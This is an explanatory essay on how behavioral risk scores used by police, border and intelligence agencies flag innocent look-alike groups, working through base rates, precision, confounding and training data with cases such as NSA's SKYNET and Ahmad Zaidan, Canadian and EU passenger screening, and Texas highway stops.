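# How behavioral risk scores mistake innocent groups for their targets

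## How a risk score turns behavior into suspicion

A risk score is a number used to rank people by how likely they are to belong to a group an agency is looking for, such as drug couriers or members of an armed group. Police, border and intelligence agencies base many of these scores on behavior, including where people travel, whom they call, and how they use phones and money. Innocent people can also get high scores if their work or family life leads them to behave like the targets.

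In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a program named SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for people who moved and called like al-Qaeda couriers. According to slides that The Intercept (2015) published, the highest score on the route between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan reported on al-Qaeda, had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and "absolutely" denied being a member. He was already under suspicion and had a watch-list number, but the score seemed to support that suspicion with the kind of phone records his job would have produced anyway.

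### From records to a flag

Mara is a hypothetical interpreter who works for aid groups on both sides of a border. Police in her country are looking for couriers who carry cash for a smuggling ring, and she is not one of them. The couriers are the *targets*, the actual members of the group the police want to find.

The score is built from the phone company's log. Each line records a phone number, a time, the cell tower that carried the call and the number at the other end. Software reduces a month of these lines to *features*, or measured facts, such as 44 different cell towers, five overnight trips to the border district, one change of SIM card and 85% of calls incoming. The police want to know whether Mara carries cash for the ring. Phone logs don't record that, so the police use each feature as a *behavioral proxy*, something measurable that they think goes along with what they cannot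 observe. Real lists are similar. NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of briefing slides, includes incoming calls only, "excessive SIM or handset swapping", frequent power-downs, travel companions and common contacts.

Next the system combines the features. Suppose it gives half a point per tower, 5 points per overnight trip, 10 per SIM change and 0.2 for each percentage point of incoming calls. Mara gets 22 + 25 + 10 + 17 = 74. A neighbor who stays home, uses 12 towers and makes as many calls as he receives gets 6 + 10 = 16. (Real systems often learn their weights from examples of known targets, and may combine features in less transparent ways than adding them up.) The system flags anyone who scores above a *threshold*, which the police have set at 70, so it flags Mara. All her points have innocent explanations. She drives to where the work is, uses a foreign SIM to avoid roaming charges, and gets more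 calls from clients than she makes to them, but the log doesn't record these reasons.

The steps between a flag and any action vary a lot. *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, by NSIRA, the watchdog for Canada's security agencies, describes one process. The CBSA received airline data on 33.9 million inbound travelers in 2019-20. Its analysts write "scenarios", combinations of passenger details that they associate with a particular offense, and software compares every passenger with every scenario. The result is match or no match, in effect a score with only two values. An officer then looks up each matching passenger in government databases and on social media, and either drops the matter or tells the airport to pull the passenger aside for questioning and perhaps a search of bags and phone. The CBSA calls this referral a "target", but it implies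 no finding against the passenger. Officers also pick passengers by hand from flight lists, each using a personal "mental model" of a risky traveler, so they can mistake innocent travelers for risky ones without software.

In other cases, outsiders cannot tell what happens after a score flags someone. Zaidan's top score on a slide does not show that anybody acted on it. He joined a lawsuit over an alleged US "kill list", and Courthouse News reported that the judge dismissed him as a plaintiff.

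### Counting the errors

Say that Mara's country has a million phone users and that 100 of them are couriers. The *base rate*, the share of the population that belongs to the group before anyone considers any evidence, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose the threshold of 70 produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
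| Total | 5,080 | 994,920 | 1,000,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of targets whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-targets whom it flags, here 5,000 of 999,900, or about 0.5%. (Analysts at the NSA called this the "false alarm rate".) An officer holding the list of 5,080 names needs to know its *precision*, the share of flagged people who are targets. Even with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate, the precision is only 80 of 5,080, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of flagged people, including Mara, are not targets, and their share is called the false discovery rate.

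Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this system. It is right about 99.5% of the population, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99%. Couriers are 160 times as likely as everyone else to be flagged (80% against 0.5%), a multiple that statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but only 1 person in 10,000 is a courier, so nearly everyone the system flags is innocent. Raising the threshold to 80 would spare Mara and probably many others like her, but the system would miss more couriers.

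Real counts are harder to find. In Canada, officers referred 15% of the passengers they assessed in 2019-20, and on average about a quarter of referrals led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. Across the 12 scenarios that NSIRA sampled, that share ranged from 4.8% to 72.7%. For many scenarios, fewer than 5% of the passengers who matched produced any result. The share of passengers who produced a result is a rough measure of precision and may overstate it, because a "result" need not be a confirmed offense. The detection rate also depends on the table's unflagged column, and it is unknown because the CBSA did not track passengers who passed through unflagged and were later found to have broken the rules.

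European figures show a similar gap. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that automated screening of airline booking records in EU states flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. After human review, officials passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities, so reviewers rejected roughly four in five matches. The EU's highest court used a slightly worse figure, five wrong matches out of six, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a commentary from the digital rights group EDRi. Some of the passengers passed on may not have been targets either, so true precision may be lower still. Automated screening also includes watch-list checks, so these totals cannot show how accurate the behavioral checks were on their own.

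### Why agencies score behavior anyway

Nobody can observe membership in a smuggling ring or the intention to join an armed group, and a watch list catches only people the police already know about. The European Commission stresses that booking data can pick out offenders unknown to any police force. Its examples of warning signs include tickets from travel agencies that traffickers use, routes both longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveler would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. In one case it describes, police arrested a previously unknown passenger with 4 kg of heroin after the booking matched criteria drawn from earlier smugglers. In another, the criteria indicated a possible trip to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the traveler was involved in a violent extremist organization.

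The EU's data protection board, the EDPB, answered that one must weigh a small number of success stories against the mass of data that the states process. That seems right, because we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many people were screened.

The agencies can make a stronger argument from the table than from anecdotes. To find 80 of the 100 couriers by random checks, the police would have to check about 800,000 people. With the score, they check 5,080, so if they are going to check people anyway, nearly everyone avoids a check because of the score. The score may also only determine whom an officer looks at next. Under EU law, an official must review every automated match before it can count against a passenger, and in Canada officers drop 85% of the cases at their desks, presumably without the passenger noticing.

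How far this goes depends on whether the score beats random selection and on what "looking" involves. In Canada, nobody could say whether the score did better, because the CBSA kept no results from random checks. NSIRA also found that 11 of the 12 sampled scenarios lacked an adequate justification for their indicators. In a reply published with the review, the CBSA said it was satisfied that the justification existed but agreed that it should document it better. As for what looking involves, a desk check takes away some of a passenger's privacy, while a closer look on a Texas highway can mean a roadside search.

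### Look-alikes, protected traits and broad definitions

In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a colleague in the morning and went with her to a business meeting. At the request of the US Border Patrol, sheriff's deputies pulled him over, held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Tau and Burke (2025) describe the program behind such stops in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Cameras read license plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Federal agents then pass tips to local police, who find a traffic violation to justify the stop. The Border Patrol's parent agency says that a strict policy framework, federal law and the constitution govern its use of the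 plate readers. It is unclear how often the tips are right. The deputy who searched Schott's car and found nothing said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens." One former agent claimed an 85% success rate at finding contraband, while a former official in another sector knew of no seizures that came from plate patterns alone.

Schott belongs to a *look-alike group*, people who are not targets but whose work, family or circumstances produce the same measured behavior as a target's. Smugglers make quick overnight trips to the border region, and so do people with meetings there. Other look-alike groups are Mara's fellow interpreters, a courier's relatives, who call and visit him because he is family, and reporters on Zaidan's beat. The security analyst Peter Bergen told The Intercept that by the standard of contacts and access "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect."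 Nothing in Tau and Burke's account suggests that Schott's ethnicity, religion or sex had anything to do with the flag.

Those three are *protected traits*, characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Sometimes a feature that looks like behavior mostly reflects one of these traits, and unequal treatment through such a stand-in is *proxy discrimination*. Canada's scenarios openly mixed traits with behavior. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017) lists age, gender and nationality alongside time spent abroad and travel patterns. The CBSA had taken steps to keep its scenarios from relying mainly on protected traits, but NSIRA still found instances where the "behavioural" indicators tracked national origin closely or were so broad (traveling on a passport, for example) that they excluded few people. A passenger can match a scenario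 like that because she comes from a country it singles out, even if she does nothing that resembles an offender's behavior and has no unusual job or family tie. NSIRA called this a risk of discrimination but did not conclude that discrimination had occurred, partly because nobody had collected the data needed to settle the question.

Distinguishing these problems matters because their fixes have little in common. Deleting nationality from the data would not keep Schott from being pulled over, and comparing flag rates across ethnic groups would not reveal his problem. Teaching the system to recognize business trips would not help the airline passenger.

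One person can come under suspicion through both his job and a habit associated with ethnicity. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's route came with his job, driving for a small company that carries parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to families in Mexico. A Texas officer stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, found no contraband, and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor told Tau and Burke that the money came from customers in Latino communities, who are used to paying in cash. Prosecutors never brought charges, but the company's owner put the legal bill at $20,000.

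All of these are mistakes by the agency's own standards, assuming it wants to catch smugglers. A similar assumption fails in Xinjiang, in northwest China, where Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism did not seem to be a central goal. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* reverse-engineered a phone app that connects police there to a central surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system flags people who use more electricity than "normal", and the app treats people as suspicious if they do not socialize with neighbors, often avoid using the front door, or use any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. Some of the people flagged are sent to political education camps. The researchers could not see inside the central system, but much of it appeared to run on simple if-then rules. Most of the suspicious behaviors were neutral with respect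 to ethnicity and religion, although the wider campaign targets Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

If the target is anyone who departs from an official idea of normal life, a woman who avoids her front door is a target, and it would be odd to call her flag a false positive. A system that flags people like her could have 100% precision. Detection rate, false positive rate and precision are all measured against a given definition of the target, so improving them would not help her.

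A rough way to tell an error from a broad definition is to ask whether learning the truth should end officials' suspicion. For Schott, an empty car should have ended the matter. In Xinjiang, confirming that someone uses WhatsApp doesn't clear them, because using it is itself the ground for suspicion. Zaidan's case is harder to classify. The NSA slide that labeled him a "member of Al-Qa'ida" also noted that he "works for Al Jazeera", so the analysts had the innocent explanation in front of them. If they were looking for members, he seems to have been an error, unless they held evidence that the slides leave out. If they were looking for anyone whose movements might lead to bin Laden, a reporter who repeatedly interviewed bin Laden fit that description.

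## Why a small innocent group can fill most of the flags

The table for Mara's country put all 5,000 wrongly flagged people in a single row, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes are spread evenly across the public or fall mostly on people like her.

### Three groups instead of two

Each group's flags are its size times its flag rate. Let T, L and E be the numbers of targets, look-alikes and everyone else. Let d be the detection rate, a the share of look-alikes whom the system flags, and b the share of everyone else. Then:

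precision = (T × d) / (T × d + L × a + E × b)

Suppose a larger country has 10 million phone users. It has 100 couriers and 20,000 interpreters, aid workers and traders who regularly cross the border for work.

| | People | Flag rate | Flags | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1% |
| Look-alikes | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 79% |
| Everyone else | 9,979,900 | 0.01% | 998 | 20% |
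| Total | 10,000,000 | | 5,048 | 100% |

About 1% of the flags go to actual targets, and 79% go to look-alikes, who are 0.2% of the population. The rest of the public outnumbers look-alikes 499 to 1, but the system is 2,000 times as likely to flag any given look-alike, so look-alikes get about four times as many flags as the rest of the public.

Engineers would improve precision more by halving the flag rate for the look-alikes than by halving it for everyone else. The first change would raise precision from 0.99% to 1.64%, and the second would raise it only to 1.10%.

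A developer who tests the system on random non-targets will measure a false positive rate of about 0.05% (4,998 of 9,999,900). That figure is correct for the public as a whole, but the rate for look-alikes is 400 times higher. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain about two look-alikes, and there is a two-in-three chance that the system would flag none of them. It would flag some in a much larger sample, but the developer would still see only a low overall rate unless somebody checked who had been flagged.

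In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025) calculates how such gaps grow when a system counts suspicious matches. In a hypothetical example, two neighborhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the police flag anyone who matches at least three of 100 items. Residents of one neighborhood match each item by chance 0.5% of the time. Residents of the other, who leave more traces in police data, do so 2% of the time. The first neighborhood gets about 1,400 false flags and the second about 32,300, so a match rate four times as high produces 23 times as many false flags.

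Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags but can concentrate the remaining ones in a small group. Pollanen tested this on 30,162 people from US census data, using an invented rule that counted 15 attributes such as long working hours, large capital gains and foreign birth. Nobody in the data was a target, so every flag was false. Asian and Pacific Islander men, 2% of the sample, had the most matches on average. They received 5% of the flags at a threshold of five matches and 17% at a threshold of eight. The higher threshold spared most of them, along with nearly everyone else, and their 17% was only about 16 people. White men, 60% of the sample, still received 72% of the flags. The exercise is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

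### Why more features may not help

A precision of 1% tempts a developer to add features that would raise the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the system flags couriers divided by the rate at which it flags non-targets. Before any evidence, the odds that a random person in the example is a courier are about 1 to 100,000. The system flags 50% of couriers and 0.05% of non-targets, a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 100 after a flag. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be about 100,000.

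*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same calculation to scores that predict violence by US defendants awaiting trial. If 3% of them are later arrested for a violent offense, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but existing tools reach roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves people in the same order.

Combining features could reach the higher ratio if the features were independent, meaning that people who have one are no more likely to have the others. Suppose that 60% of couriers and 3% of the public make frequent trips to the border, and that the same percentages apply to changing SIM cards and to receiving far more calls than one makes. Each feature then has a likelihood ratio of 20. With independence, the three ratios multiply to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. A fourth feature like these would raise the figure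 to 160,000, which is more than enough.

But interpreters tend to have all three because of their job. Say that 60% of the 20,000 look-alikes have each feature, the same as couriers, and that the features are independent within each group. Then:

- 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of couriers have all three, and so do 21.6% of look-alikes.
- For the public's overall rate to stay at 3%, about 2.9% of everyone else must have each feature, and only 0.0024% of them have all three.
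- Across the whole public, the share with all three is 0.2% × 21.6% + 99.8% × 0.0024%, or about 0.0456%.

The true likelihood ratio against the public is therefore 21.6 / 0.0456, or about 474. Against look-alikes it is 21.6 / 21.6, or 1, so the three features together cannot distinguish a courier from an interpreter.

Here is what happens in the same country if the police flag only people who have every feature on a list, and the list gets longer:

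| Features required | Couriers flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Others flagged | Precision, assuming independence | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12,000 | 288,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 36 | 7,200 | 8,311 | 0.4% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 22 | 4,320 | 240 | 7.4% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 13 | 2,592 | 7 | 62% | 0.50% |

About 1 in 200 of the people flagged on four features would be couriers, although a developer who assumed the features were independent would expect most of them to be. Adding more features of this kind cannot raise the couriers' share above that, because there are 200 look-alikes for every courier and each new feature removes the same fraction of both groups. Lengthening the list does clear almost everybody else, so the false positive rate keeps falling while the look-alikes' share of the flags rises from 4% to 99%.

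Statisticians call this *confounding*. A common cause, here the job, makes things occur together even though they don't directly affect one another. Working in two countries leads to both border trips and SIM card changes, though the trips don't cause the changes. An analyst who doesn't know that Mara is an interpreter will count her job as three pieces of evidence against her.

One feature that differs between couriers and interpreters would improve precision more than several that they share. If 60% of couriers but only 6% of look-alikes had the fourth feature, it would cut the flagged look-alikes from 4,320 to about 260 and raise precision to about 4.6%.

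The courier example is extreme because its look-alikes match couriers on every feature, but innocent people who only partly resemble the target can also make up most of the flags. In a calculation about defendants, Pollanen compares two groups that commit violent offenses at the same rate, 3%, and assumes a tool that flags 62% of the future offenders in each. The tool counts ten moderately correlated risk markers, such as past arrests. In one group, people who will not offend have each marker 15% of the time. In the other, which the police watch more closely, they have each marker 35% of the time, though they still have far fewer markers than the offenders. Precision is 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. These results come from assumed numbers, not measurements of a real tool.

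A long record can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Someone who was near the border on Monday is likely to be there on Tuesday, so the second day adds little new evidence. By a rough estimate in Pollanen's earlier paper, if routines persist for about a month, 365 daily locations provide only about as much evidence as six independent observations.

A long list of features offers less protection than it seems to, even when the features are independent. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 attributes and an innocent person matches each one 0.5% of the time. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 1 in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). But Pollanen calculates that a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

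### What reviews of pattern searches concluded

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies became interested in searching large databases for terrorists whom nobody yet suspected. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that this would not work. They accepted following links from known suspects, which they thought could have exposed the September 11 plot, but objected to starting from a statistical pattern. Card companies learn what fraud looks like from thousands of cases a year, they wrote, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each is different. Without a reliable pattern, a search would overwhelm investigators with false leads.

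They also proposed a legal standard under which a suspect's actions should fit a pattern of terrorist planning "while not fitting any common pattern of lawful behavior." In effect, the standard requires that no sizable look-alike group exist, and the border features above would fail it.

*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by a National Research Council committee that included computer scientists, statisticians and a police chief, called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal." The committee's reason was close to the look-alike problem. Without a clear definition of a threat, an unusual pattern will probably match many more benign activities than terrorist ones. The committee was more open than Jonas and Harper to searching for *known* patterns, such as those of earlier plots, but only to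 decide where people should look next. It said officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny anyone their rights, based on such a match alone.

The National Research Council also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then in use. That weakens the case for those programs, but it also means the reviewers based their argument mostly on the structure of the problem rather than on measured failures.

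Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature on predicting terrorism by algorithm and described practical and statistical problems with the approach. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, argue that EU lawmakers and the EU's highest court have not addressed the base-rate problem in passenger screening and rely on human reviewers to catch the errors. Algorithms have improved greatly since 2006, but they still cannot separate two groups whose recorded behavior is the same.

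### When a 1% list is worth having

Defenders of these searches can accept this arithmetic and still want the list. Abbott Analytics (2010), a data-mining blog, quotes an unnamed NSA data miner at second hand: "we'll probably be wrong 99 percent of the time." The data miner added that being right 1% of the time was far better than the 1 in 100 million chance of being right by guessing. The same comparison with random checks favored the score in Mara's country.

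Taipale (2007), who ran a technology policy center, gave a US Senate committee a fuller version of this reply in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Answering Jonas and Harper directly, Taipale argued that any appreciable "lift", or improvement on the base rate, helps an agency direct its limited resources, as long as a match leads only to further investigation and never automatically to serious consequences.

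One of Jonas and Harper's examples shows how large the lift can be. After September 11, the owner of a data company called Seisint searched its records for likely terrorists, using ethnicity and religion among other criteria, and produced a list of 1,200 names. Five of the 19 hijackers were on it, a hit rate about 66,000 times higher than picking Americans at random would give. Jonas and Harper cite the list as a failure because more than 99% of it was wrong. Their better objection is that he made it after the attacks, when the perpetrators and their methods were known, an advantage he would not have had in searching for the next plot.

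So the list can be useful, and whether to use it depends on what each check involves. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, proposes comparing the benefit of the attacks a system stops with the money it requires and the liberties it takes away. Card-fraud detection passes this test easily because a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder, as Schneier (2007) points out in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*. In the courier example, the police make about 101 checks for each courier they find. If a check is ten minutes at a desk, that comes to 17 hours of work per courier, which seems worthwhile. If it is a roadside search like Alek Schott's, the police hold about 100 innocent people for each courier. If it is a two-week investigation, the whole list would take one investigator nearly 200 years.

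An agency can run out of people to review results long before that. Quartz's *Simple math shows why the NSA's Facebook spying is a fool's errand* cites Binney, a former NSA official, who said that analysts had helped improve the odds of finding a person of interest from perhaps 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even then, the agency did not have enough people to go through the results.

Random search is also a weak baseline, since no agency would work that way. The National Research Council wanted programs to meet a tougher standard than "better than doing nothing." It is fairer to compare a program with what the same investigators would otherwise be doing. In August 2001 the FBI assigned a single agent, who had no experience with counterterrorism leads, to find a future hijacker already linked to al-Qaeda. Jonas and Harper thought a private investigator might have used public records to find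 him and an associate, who was listed in the San Diego phone book.

Taipale proposed screening in stages, starting with simple checks and using more intrusive ones only on people who remain flagged. How well this works depends on what the second stage measures. Suppose it passes half of the couriers and 1% of innocent people. If look-alikes are no likelier to pass than other innocent people, the 5,048 flags shrink to about 75, of which 25 are couriers, and precision rises to 33%. But if the second stage measures other behavior that results from the same job, half of the look-alikes pass too. About 2,000 of them remain, and precision is only 1.2%. In testimony, Taipale assumed "multiple independent models" for activities such as illegal immigration, identity theft and money transfers. An undocumented worker who sends wages home and uses someone else's papers could match all three. A second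 stage that uses a different kind of evidence, such as confirmation from an employer, could separate the groups, but it would mean collecting more information about thousands of innocent people.

Even minor checks add up when the same people keep facing them. If the police ran the courier system every month and each month's flags were independent, it would flag 93% of look-alikes at least once in a year, compared with 0.12% of everyone else. If the flags instead follow from stable habits, which seems more likely when those habits come from a job, the system would flag the same 4,000 people every month.

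The public may not object if it sees only the average false positive rate. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% in air travel. The researchers suggested that Finns' high trust in the authorities might explain this, but also questioned how well people can weigh privacy harms to others. The courier system's average of 0.05% would look excellent by that standard, even though the system flags one interpreter in five.

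## Training data that does not say who is innocent

The courier examples took every group's flag rate as given, but in a real system those rates result from training. A developer gives software called a *classifier* examples of targets and of other people, and it finds features that separate them. A police force usually has a short list of known targets but rarely has a list of people it knows to be innocent. The easiest way to get *negative examples*, the people the classifier is trained to treat as non-targets, is therefore to draw them at random from the population.

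### What random strangers teach a classifier

Suppose the police in Mara's country know of ten couriers and draw 1,000 phone users at random as negative examples. Each courier used at least 35 cell towers in a month, and nearly all of the random users used fewer than 20. The rule "flag anyone with more than 30 towers" then gets almost every example right, so training can stop with a classifier that only separates people who travel a lot from people who don't.

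The random sample does little to correct this. If look-alikes are again 0.2% of the population, about two of the 1,000 strangers will be look-alikes. Wrongly flagging both adds only 0.2 percentage points to the false positive rate, so the developer would probably be pleased with the result.

If the developer replaces the 1,000 strangers with 1,000 interpreters, counting towers no longer separates them from the couriers, so the classifier has to use some other difference, if the phone log contains one. For example, interpreters might call the same few offices every weekday while couriers don't. The classifier changes even though the couriers' records stay the same, because it learns the difference between two sets of examples, and "courier" is just the developer's name for one of them.

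Interpreters alone would also be a poor choice, because a classifier trained only on them might flag students and retired people, who, like couriers, don't call offices every weekday. A mixture of strangers and look-alikes would work better, but someone would have to think of the look-alike groups in advance, find their members' phones and be fairly sure that the owners are innocent. If a few of the interpreters carry cash for the ring, the classifier will learn to pass couriers who use interpreting as cover.

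Random samples mostly avoid this last problem. If 100 people in a million are couriers, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. The people sampled are almost certainly innocent, but hardly any of them are people the system is likely to mistake for couriers.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

The NSA's analysts drew their negative examples at random when they built SKYNET. According to NSA slides dated June 2012, the analysts started with seven phone identities (each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity number) that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They used about 80 features of how people called and traveled, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. According to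 an early slide, couriers travel more often than typical phone users, judging by the number of cell towers they used.

Their first detector averaged the couriers' features into a single profile and scored every phone by how closely it matched. To test it, they set one courier aside, built the profile from the other six, checked how well the missing one scored, and repeated this for each of the seven. This is *leave-one-out* testing, a sensible approach when there are so few cases. To count false positives, they needed non-targets, and they wrote: "Assume that random draws of Pakistani selectors are nontargets." (A selector is a phone identity.)

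In initial experiments, the detector could achieve a miss rate and a false positive rate that were both between 10% and 20%. The analysts then tested it on non-targets restricted to phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside the two countries, and did not belong to the US or its four closest intelligence partners. It performed "much worse" on these. The analysts don't describe the earlier non-targets, which were presumably easier to tell from couriers. The measured error rate therefore depended heavily on which phones were used to represent innocent people.

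The analysts next used a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that vote on each phone. Each tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The averaged profile had used only the couriers, so a poor choice of non-targets could distort its test but not the detector itself. A random forest learns from both sides, and a poor choice distorts both. The analysts gave it 100,000 random phones, later added more suspected couriers, and reported the false positive rate at the threshold where the system missed half of the known couriers. Multiplying each rate by 55 million gives the last column:

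| Detector | Suspected couriers used in training | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Wrong flags among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged profile, all features | Seven known identities | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Averaged profile, outgoing features only | Seven known identities | 43% | 23,650,000 |
| Random forest, outgoing features only | Seven known identities | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, outgoing features only | The seven plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

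The profile built from outgoing features was little better than chance, since flagging phones at random would give a false positive rate of 50% at the same miss rate. The random forest was far better, but if there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, its best version would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. With 100 couriers, precision would be about 1%. No slide shows that the NSA acted on such a list. The analysts looked at the 100 and the 500 highest scores instead.

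The lowest rate, 0.008%, amounts to eight phones in a sample of 100,000. The analysts don't report who owned those eight, though looking them up would have been an easy way to learn which innocent people the classifier mistakes for couriers.

The detection rate is even less certain. Half of seven is three and a half, so the system must have found either three or four of the held-out identities. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 18% to 90% if it found four, and 10% to 82% if it found three. The test therefore can't show whether the system finds most couriers.

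Even those wide intervals are valid only if the seven identities are independent examples, and the analysts don't state how many people they came from. The NSA treated frequent SIM changes as a sign of a suspicious phone, so a single courier could have supplied two of the seven. If one of his identities were held out for testing, the other would still be in the training data, which would make the test too easy.

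Another measure on the same slide, the *mean reciprocal rank*, got worse when the analysts added the extra training examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It averages one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, so a larger number is better. The false positive rate, however, improved more than twentyfold. With seven cases, one courier slipping from second place to fourth would be enough to cause the drop in mean reciprocal rank. Neither change is strong evidence about the effect of the extra examples.

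### When earlier suspicion counts as proof

The extra training examples came from a store of intelligence reports called Anchory. The analysts searched it for reports with a particular office's code and the word "courier", took the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They then trained the classifier on those phones as examples of couriers. A phone could be labeled a courier's partly because of how it traveled, and the classifier would then learn that couriers travel that way.

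This route could have added a reporter or a driver to the training data, but not a courier who stayed at home and sent messages through a nephew. A report that contains the word "courier" can also contain the phone number of the courier's brother, or of someone cleared in the report. The slides don't include a count of the added phones or mention any check on who owned them.

If the analysts measured the fall to 0.008% on the seven original identities, as they appear to have done, it is some evidence that the added phones had something in common with real couriers. But a classifier that had only become better at recognizing frequent travelers would show the same improvement, because the couriers traveled often and most owners of the random phones did not.

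The analysts had no list of couriers to check against for the full population of 55 million, so they counted how many high scorers the NSA was already watching, or had "tasked". They found 21 in the top 500, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. They found six in the top 100, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, which they called a 46-fold improvement. They concluded that they were "on the right track."

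The overlap shows that the scores were far from random, but not that the high scorers were couriers, because tasking records a suspicion and people can attract suspicion for many reasons. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included people with alleged ties to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". A Pakistani intelligence officer might interest the NSA and travel a courier's routes without being a courier, and the measure would still count the officer as a success.

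Suppose analysts tend to task phones for surveillance when the owners move through militant areas, and the classifier gives phones high scores for the same reason. The analysts and the classifier will then agree whether or not the owners are guilty. Adding the tasked phones to the next round of training would make them agree even more.

The other 479 phones in the top 500 were untasked, meaning they were not already being watched, and the analysts presented some of these as a success too. On the next slide, they reported "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns." A phone near the top of the ranking counted as confirmation if it was already being watched and could count as a discovery if it was not. No single high-scoring phone could therefore count against the detector, although a near-zero overlap between the top 500 and the phones already being watched would have.

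To avoid this circularity, the analysts would have had to investigate a random sample of high scorers using evidence other than phone records, and count the couriers among them. The slides report no such check. But the analysts did present the work as an experiment with preliminary results, and they stated its main assumption openly. They wrote that the number of tasked phones was "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

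### Ahmad Zaidan's score

Al Jazeera bureau chief Ahmad Zaidan's top score comes from the same NSA presentation as the seven couriers and the error rates. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) calls him the program's highest-rated target overall, but the NSA slide ranks his phone first only among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore.

The analysts had reasons for choosing that route. Another set of NSA slides contains a rough map of a courier's path "as described by the targets" and a list of questions to answer with phone data. The questions include who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, whom the traveler called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterward. A person was then supposed to evaluate the resulting travel reports. A bureau chief who traveled to interview militants and their associates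 would have phone records similar to a courier's on many of these questions.

Zaidan's work also brought him unusually close to al-Qaeda's real couriers. According to The Intercept, a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice in 2002, and another tape arrived at his office gate in 2004. In December 2011, six months before the date on the slides, Al Jazeera broadcast his documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan, for which he had interviewed Taliban fighters, government officials and other journalists. This work could easily have produced months of suspicious phone records, although the slides don't give the dates of the data behind his score.

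Letters from bin Laden's compound are good evidence for the innocent explanation. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to ask for Zaidan's questions for the planned documentary, and wanted any other influence on it to be indirect. In an earlier letter he worried that journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", might be under surveillance without knowing it, and that somebody could hide a tracking chip in their belongings. He wrote about Zaidan as an outsider who was useful and possibly dangerous to meet. US forces collected the letters after killing bin Laden in 2011, so the government had them when the analysts made the slide, though the analysts may never have seen them.

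The slide lists Zaidan as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either. In a statement, he said that inferring membership from a journalist's contact book, call logs or sources was an "absurd distortion of the truth". The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to tell The Intercept why he was on a watch list, and the presentation contains no evidence of either membership.

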